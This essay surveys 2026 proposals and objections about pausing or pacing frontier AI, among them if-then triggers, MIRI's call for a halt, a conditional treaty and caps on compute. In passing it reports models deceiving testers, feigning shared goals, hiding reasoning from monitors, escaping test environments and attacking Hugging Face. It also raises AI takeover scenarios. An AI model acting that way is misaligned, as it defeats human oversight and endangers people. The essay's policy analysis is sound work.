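Some critics propose retroactive if-then commitments, meaning that companies should act as though they had signed the commitments a cautious person would have written in 2020. Such a person might have called for a pause as soon as an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals, and models have since done both in tests. Companies would then have to stop development until, at a minimum, safety researchers agreed on the necessary safeguards and the companies had fully installed them. An ambiguous result would be enough to require a pause, because these critics think development should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

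The proposal addresses a real weakness in if-then commitments. People get used to each new ability, and a threshold that sounded alarming when it was far away can seem unreasonable when a product is about to cross it. Anthropic dropped its lower threshold for automated research two weeks after saying it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed it.

However, nobody signed a commitment in 2020, so each critic can imagine a different one. A person writing one then might have chosen to pause at abilities that turned out to be fairly harmless. Deceptive behavior in an experiment is a reason to distrust a model, but it doesn't show that the model could do great damage. The condition for restarting is also very demanding. Some safety researchers think no existing safeguard would work, so a pause that lasted until they all agreed might never end.

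A more practical version would use the promises companies did make. A company could tighten a threshold immediately but would have to wait a year for a looser one to take effect. Under that rule, Anthropic's lower research threshold would have applied until February 2027. This wouldn't satisfy people who want a pause today, but it would stop companies from moving a threshold just as their models reach it.

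### No adequate safeguards

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI since long before the current boom, objects to the second half of the commitment. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, so systems as general as a person will probably soon lead to superintelligence. A superintelligent system will very likely pursue goals, and if it is built with anything like today's methods, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. Since people couldn't stop such a system, the expected outcome is human extinction. MIRI therefore calls for an aggressive policy response rather than better versions of current precautions.

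If MIRI is right that nobody knows how to build adequate safeguards, a commitment to have them ready is a commitment to stop development. A conditional rule could in principle satisfy this objection if its trigger were low enough and regulators admitted that the safeguards didn't exist, but regulators might accept inadequate ones instead.

Nate Soares of MIRI makes this point in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses to a proposal for slowing AI down. Soares expects people who use AI to study alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals, to settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks they would probably carry on, even though the honest conclusion would probably be to back off. Soares still sees some chance that a slowdown would produce evidence that convinced world leaders to shut development down.

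Mowshowitz raises a related objection to Amodei's second essay on pacing. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory and accepts much of it for today's systems, because safeguards mostly solve their problems. But he considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, persuading every company to copy Anthropic would not be enough.

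The evidence so far doesn't show whether conditional rules can satisfy people who expect powerful AI soon. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, so their safe behavior is weak evidence that the same precautions would work for much stronger models. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is an if-then commitment, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince the company.

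### Proof of safety before any further progress

Häggström compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometers per hour, and he thinks the driver should stop. Amodei's first essay on pacing seemed to him to suggest slowing to about 50. After reading the second essay, he revised that figure to 85.

Suppose danger begins at one of the next ten doublings of capability, each equally likely. After five doublings, the chance of having reached the dangerous level is 50 percent, whether they took two years or ten. Slowing development delays the danger but doesn't change the level at which it begins. The delay reduces total risk only if people use the extra time to find that level or to make crossing it survivable. A trigger helps only if something observable happens before models reach that level.

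Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, thinks dangerous AI may be close. He calls for braking AI development almost immediately because of METR's finding that AI is greatly speeding up research at Anthropic. He quotes Cotra, who called the finding the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years.

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, wants companies to have clear evidence that a system is safe before they let AI rapidly improve itself. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) would still let them spread existing technology and build specialized systems, such as models that predict the shapes of proteins. Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group ControlAI, goes further in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) and wants governments to ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning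 shot".

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 percent. If the risk is that large, even a rule that catches most dangerous models leaves a very large danger. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026) objects to any rule that waits for evidence.

### The case for waiting

Many people who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe still don't want companies to stop now. One reason is that a developer can use its lead only once. If the most careful companies are two years ahead of the rest, they could pause for almost two years and still be first. But if they use up that time now, they won't have it when their models are close to dangerous, which is when researchers could learn the most from those models.

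In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the economics writer Nicholas Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. He expects that if the leaders in AI paused now, weaker competitors would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not influence its content.

Supporters of a later pause also point out that before OpenAI launched its language model GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had nothing resembling a general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they worked mostly on theory and toy problems. This was a good argument against pausing early on, but it is much weaker in 2026. Researchers now have plenty to study in models that hide their reasoning from monitors, break out of test environments and coordinate attacks.

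Whether to pause now or save the pause for later depends on how likely developers are to recognize the right moment and stop. Suppose a month of study just before AI becomes dangerous is worth three months of study today. Saving the pause is then better only if the chance that developers will notice that point and stop is more than one in three. If the later month is worth only two months today, the chance has to be more than one in two.

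Events in 2026 give some reason for doubt. OpenAI paused only after the attack on Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and colleagues note that METR's investigation in August showed the incident was worse than OpenAI had implied in its first account.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, argues against what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). According to the summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants a global pause but expects efforts to get one to fail. His fallback is for careful companies to stay ahead and use their lead for safety work near the end, and he thinks persuading those companies or their most worried employees to quit would wreck it. He also wants the most safety-minded companies to try to agree on a pause among themselves, according to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the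 AI Race* (Pace, 2026).

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that the fallback amounts to an open race. He compared it with a bluntly nationalist plan for the US to win. In both, people who consider themselves the good side speed up now in the hope of doing the necessary good things later. The comparison leaves out what each side would do with its lead, but the fallback does depend on a promise to slow down just when the leader has the most to gain from continuing.

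Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that it makes sense to seek a global pause while preparing for its failure. But he thinks the two efforts help each other more than Alexander suggests. He also thinks resignations by worried employees draw attention to the danger.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company stop work on more capable models, move the staff to safety research and existing products, and resume if others don't follow. This reverses the usual order of an if-then commitment, because the company stops first and the condition determines when it may restart.

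Irving also challenges the idea that companies can more easily agree to a pause that is conditional on others pausing. A company that makes such a promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies rarely do. A company that pauses immediately only has to decide about its own work. But it still has to decide later whether its rivals have followed, so Irving's plan only postpones the difficulty.

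### What a trigger can win that a halt cannot

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask for an immediate halt. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the researcher Daniel Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off.

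Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that generally favors faster technological progress, take a similar view. They would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and have developers who crossed one move resources to other work, which the institute calls an "if-then" approach. Fist and Khan argue that concrete thresholds could help people compromise when they mainly disagree about how much automation is possible. They also worry that if a serious danger appeared while governments were unprepared, public pressure could produce badly designed laws. Their example is a proposed ban on AI data centers, which would slow useful applications as well as dangerous research.

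Preparing for a conditional rule could also make a halt easier. For either, governments would need to know where the largest clusters of chips are, how companies use them and whether rivals are secretly training models. Some advocates of an international halt want governments to build this monitoring capacity first. They can work with supporters of conditional rules to build it, even though the two groups disagree about when to use it.

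Preparing for a halt takes time, and developers would keep improving their models in the meantime. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do. A plan to prepare for a halt doesn't meet that demand unless development slows during the preparation.

### Objections from people who doubt the danger

Conditional rules also have critics who think they go too far. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Timothy B. Lee describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like him who don't, with each side baffled by the other's view. Karnofsky's compromise is supposed to work despite such disagreements, because a skeptic loses little from a rule that never takes effect.

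The drawbacks of a conditional rule may not be small, even if no model ever reaches its trigger. Bareis and Ackerl, two scholars who study how people talk about AI, argue that stories about catastrophe have already shaped policy and created "political lock-in effects". A conditional rule could have the same effect. Agencies would hire specialists to test for the danger, companies would earn fees as assessors, and all of them would have a reason to keep the rule. Karnofsky admits that today's thresholds may turn out to be irrelevant, and that they suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. An expiry date would help, provided lawmakers could renew the rule quickly if the danger became more plausible.

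Skeptics also suspect the companies' motives. Wagman thinks it is reasonable to ask whether leading companies' calls for restraint serve their competitive interests, though the events of 2026 made the concern harder for her to dismiss. Amodei has acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to write rules in its own favor. A rule can entrench large companies even if the people who wrote it mean well, as the compute plan below illustrates.

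Another objection is that slowing down might not make anyone more careful. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that supporters of a pause rarely explain how extra time would lead to better decisions. That criticism is fair for vague proposals, but Anthropic's security repairs during its November postponement are a specific answer. They answer only part of the objection, because such repairs don't solve the problem of giving a superintelligence the right goals.

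The sharpest disagreement is over how much harm a mistaken pause would do. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would probably lead to a long "AI winter", because AI progress depends on massive investment that would be hard to restart. wolajacy also considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely because people would hardly forget about such a useful technology. Grace considers the stakes of too much regulation tiny compared with those of too little.

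The right threshold for a halt depends heavily on how much harm a mistaken halt would do. If Grace is right, even a small chance of danger justifies halting. If a mistaken halt could be as bad as a catastrophe, the probability of danger would have to exceed 50 percent. Better tests of AI models would not resolve this disagreement, because it concerns investors and governments.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

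The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in late 2024. The treaty's member countries, including at least the US and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would decide when that point had arrived. Work on narrow systems, such as those for climate modeling or finding medicines, could continue. A company could also keep developing a more general system if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002 percent per year, a level the treaty's supporters say society accepts for nuclear reactors.

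The treaty addresses the complaint that a company can't safely stop alone, and once the trigger is met it puts the burden of proof on developers. The proposed limit on the risk of losing control is extremely strict, at 0.002 percent (1 in 50,000) per year. Showing from experience alone, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that a system stayed below that limit would take about 150,000 years of operation without a loss of control. Developers would have to rely on theoretical arguments, which evaluators have no settled way to check. In practice, the treaty might therefore work as a ban after the trigger, an outcome MIRI would like more than the treaty's own supporters would.

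Development continues until the trigger is reached, so critics see the plan as a race to the brink by people who hope they can stop in time. The treaty's supporters thought that all AI was far below the dangerous level in 2024, but they left the exact level to the institutes. After the Hugging Face attack, the institutes would have had to decide whether agents that broke out of a company's systems were too close to a loss of control. Letting either country's institute order the halt alone would allow it to stop a rival, while requiring both to agree would allow either to block the halt.

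*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of another US-China plan, applies here too. Both countries may fear losing control of AI, but that doesn't settle who keeps the lead, who sets the capability thresholds or who inspects military facilities. Wagman answers that the two sides don't need to trust each other if each can make cheating easy enough to detect and its consequences serious enough to deter it.

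### Moving compute away from capability research

The AI Futures Project's compute plan doesn't depend on anyone recognizing a dangerous capability. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would first make companies report how they use their computing power and have an independent auditor check the reports. Companies would then move much of it away from making models more capable. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with an example company (the shares don't add up to exactly 100 percent):

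| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 percent | 51 percent |
| Research on more capable models | 64 percent | 19 percent |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Other research, including safety | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Idle | 7 percent | 7 percent |

In this example, the company keeps less than a third of its capability research but can serve more than twice as many customers, if each needs the same computing power as before. This makes the plan easier to defend against the charge that it sacrifices AI's benefits. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

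That would be far more than the waiting periods described earlier would achieve, and it should appeal to critics who don't trust capability triggers. It would also slow American companies' rivals somewhat. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable research to steal.

But the cap doesn't resolve Häggström's or MIRI's objections, because the research continues. Larsen and Dean think the cap most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to arrange something more lasting. One option is the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Another is the full shutdown that MIRI favors.

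A uniform cap could also protect the largest companies. Suppose a leader puts 40 percent of its 1,000 units of compute into capability research, and a challenger puts in 90 percent of its 300. Their research budgets are 400 and 270 units. A 15 percent cap would cut these to 150 and 45, so the leader's budget would go from about 1.5 times the challenger's to more than 3 times. An exemption for smaller developers would prevent this, but some of the dangerous research might then move to them.

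A trigger could delay the cap until a model crossed an agreed threshold. Until then, the only burden on skeptics would be the audits, which fits what Fist and Khan propose. But people who fear that danger will come without warning would lose the plan's main advantage, so the same groups disagree again, this time about whether the cap should be immediate or conditional.

### A stop unless developers show safety

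A reversed default would end development at a set date or capability level unless the developer had shown that it could continue safely. The earlier proposal to bar a release without a valid outside test works on the same principle, but this rule would also cover training and would require evidence of safety, not just a completed test.

A rule with a fixed date comes closest to what Ralston asks for. Officials wouldn't need to recognize when AI is about to become dangerous, because development would stop automatically on that date. The rule would also give companies a strong incentive to work on safety before then. But lawmakers can move a date, and companies would press for more time as it approached.

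The standard of proof would largely decide whom the rule satisfied. If the law required developers to confidently rule out serious misalignment, METR's review suggests that Anthropic would have had to stop work on models that METR considered low-risk. Skeptics would see that as proof the rule was unreasonable. If the law required only that the risk was probably low, Anthropic would have passed, mainly because its models had limited abilities.

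People who share MIRI's view would accept the strict version as long as regulators didn't approve a bad safety argument under pressure. The lenient version would satisfy hardly any critics who want to stop now. A law could start with the lenient standard and switch to the strict one once models could automate most AI research, since their limited ability would no longer be a good reason to consider them safe. That would bring back a capability trigger, but one that automatically leads to a stop.

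### Where the sides part

Much of the dispute is about whether dangerous abilities will appear early enough for people to act. MIRI gives the example of the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. A trigger set at the level of a weak professional would have left little time to respond. By contrast, Mythos and the Hugging Face attack revealed dangerous abilities before those abilities caused a catastrophe. These warnings are useful evidence, but they came from systems that people could still stop. A system that could tell when people were testing it might show no sign of danger until it was too late to stop it.

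The sides also disagree about whether anyone can build adequate safeguards in time. People who think this is possible see a pause as useful when it gives people time to install them. MIRI expects current methods to fail, so in its view a later trigger gives developers more time to build something nobody can control. Supporters of conditional rules could narrow this disagreement by stating in advance what result would convince them that a safeguard had failed.

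It is also unclear whether a government would act. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026), when Amodei called for slower progress in September, Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported him, but the White House pushed back. Fist and Khan expect the public and political leaders to demand action if the danger becomes clear. The record of American bank regulators suggests that officials act more reliably when the law already specifies what they must do.

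An immediate legal halt depends on the same governments that would enforce a trigger, and they would have to impose it with less evidence than a trigger would provide and against more opposition. Critics who doubt that a government would enforce a trigger therefore have little reason to expect it to order a halt today. They have more reason to press companies to stop voluntarily, as Häggström does, or to try a pause like Irving's that ends if nobody follows.
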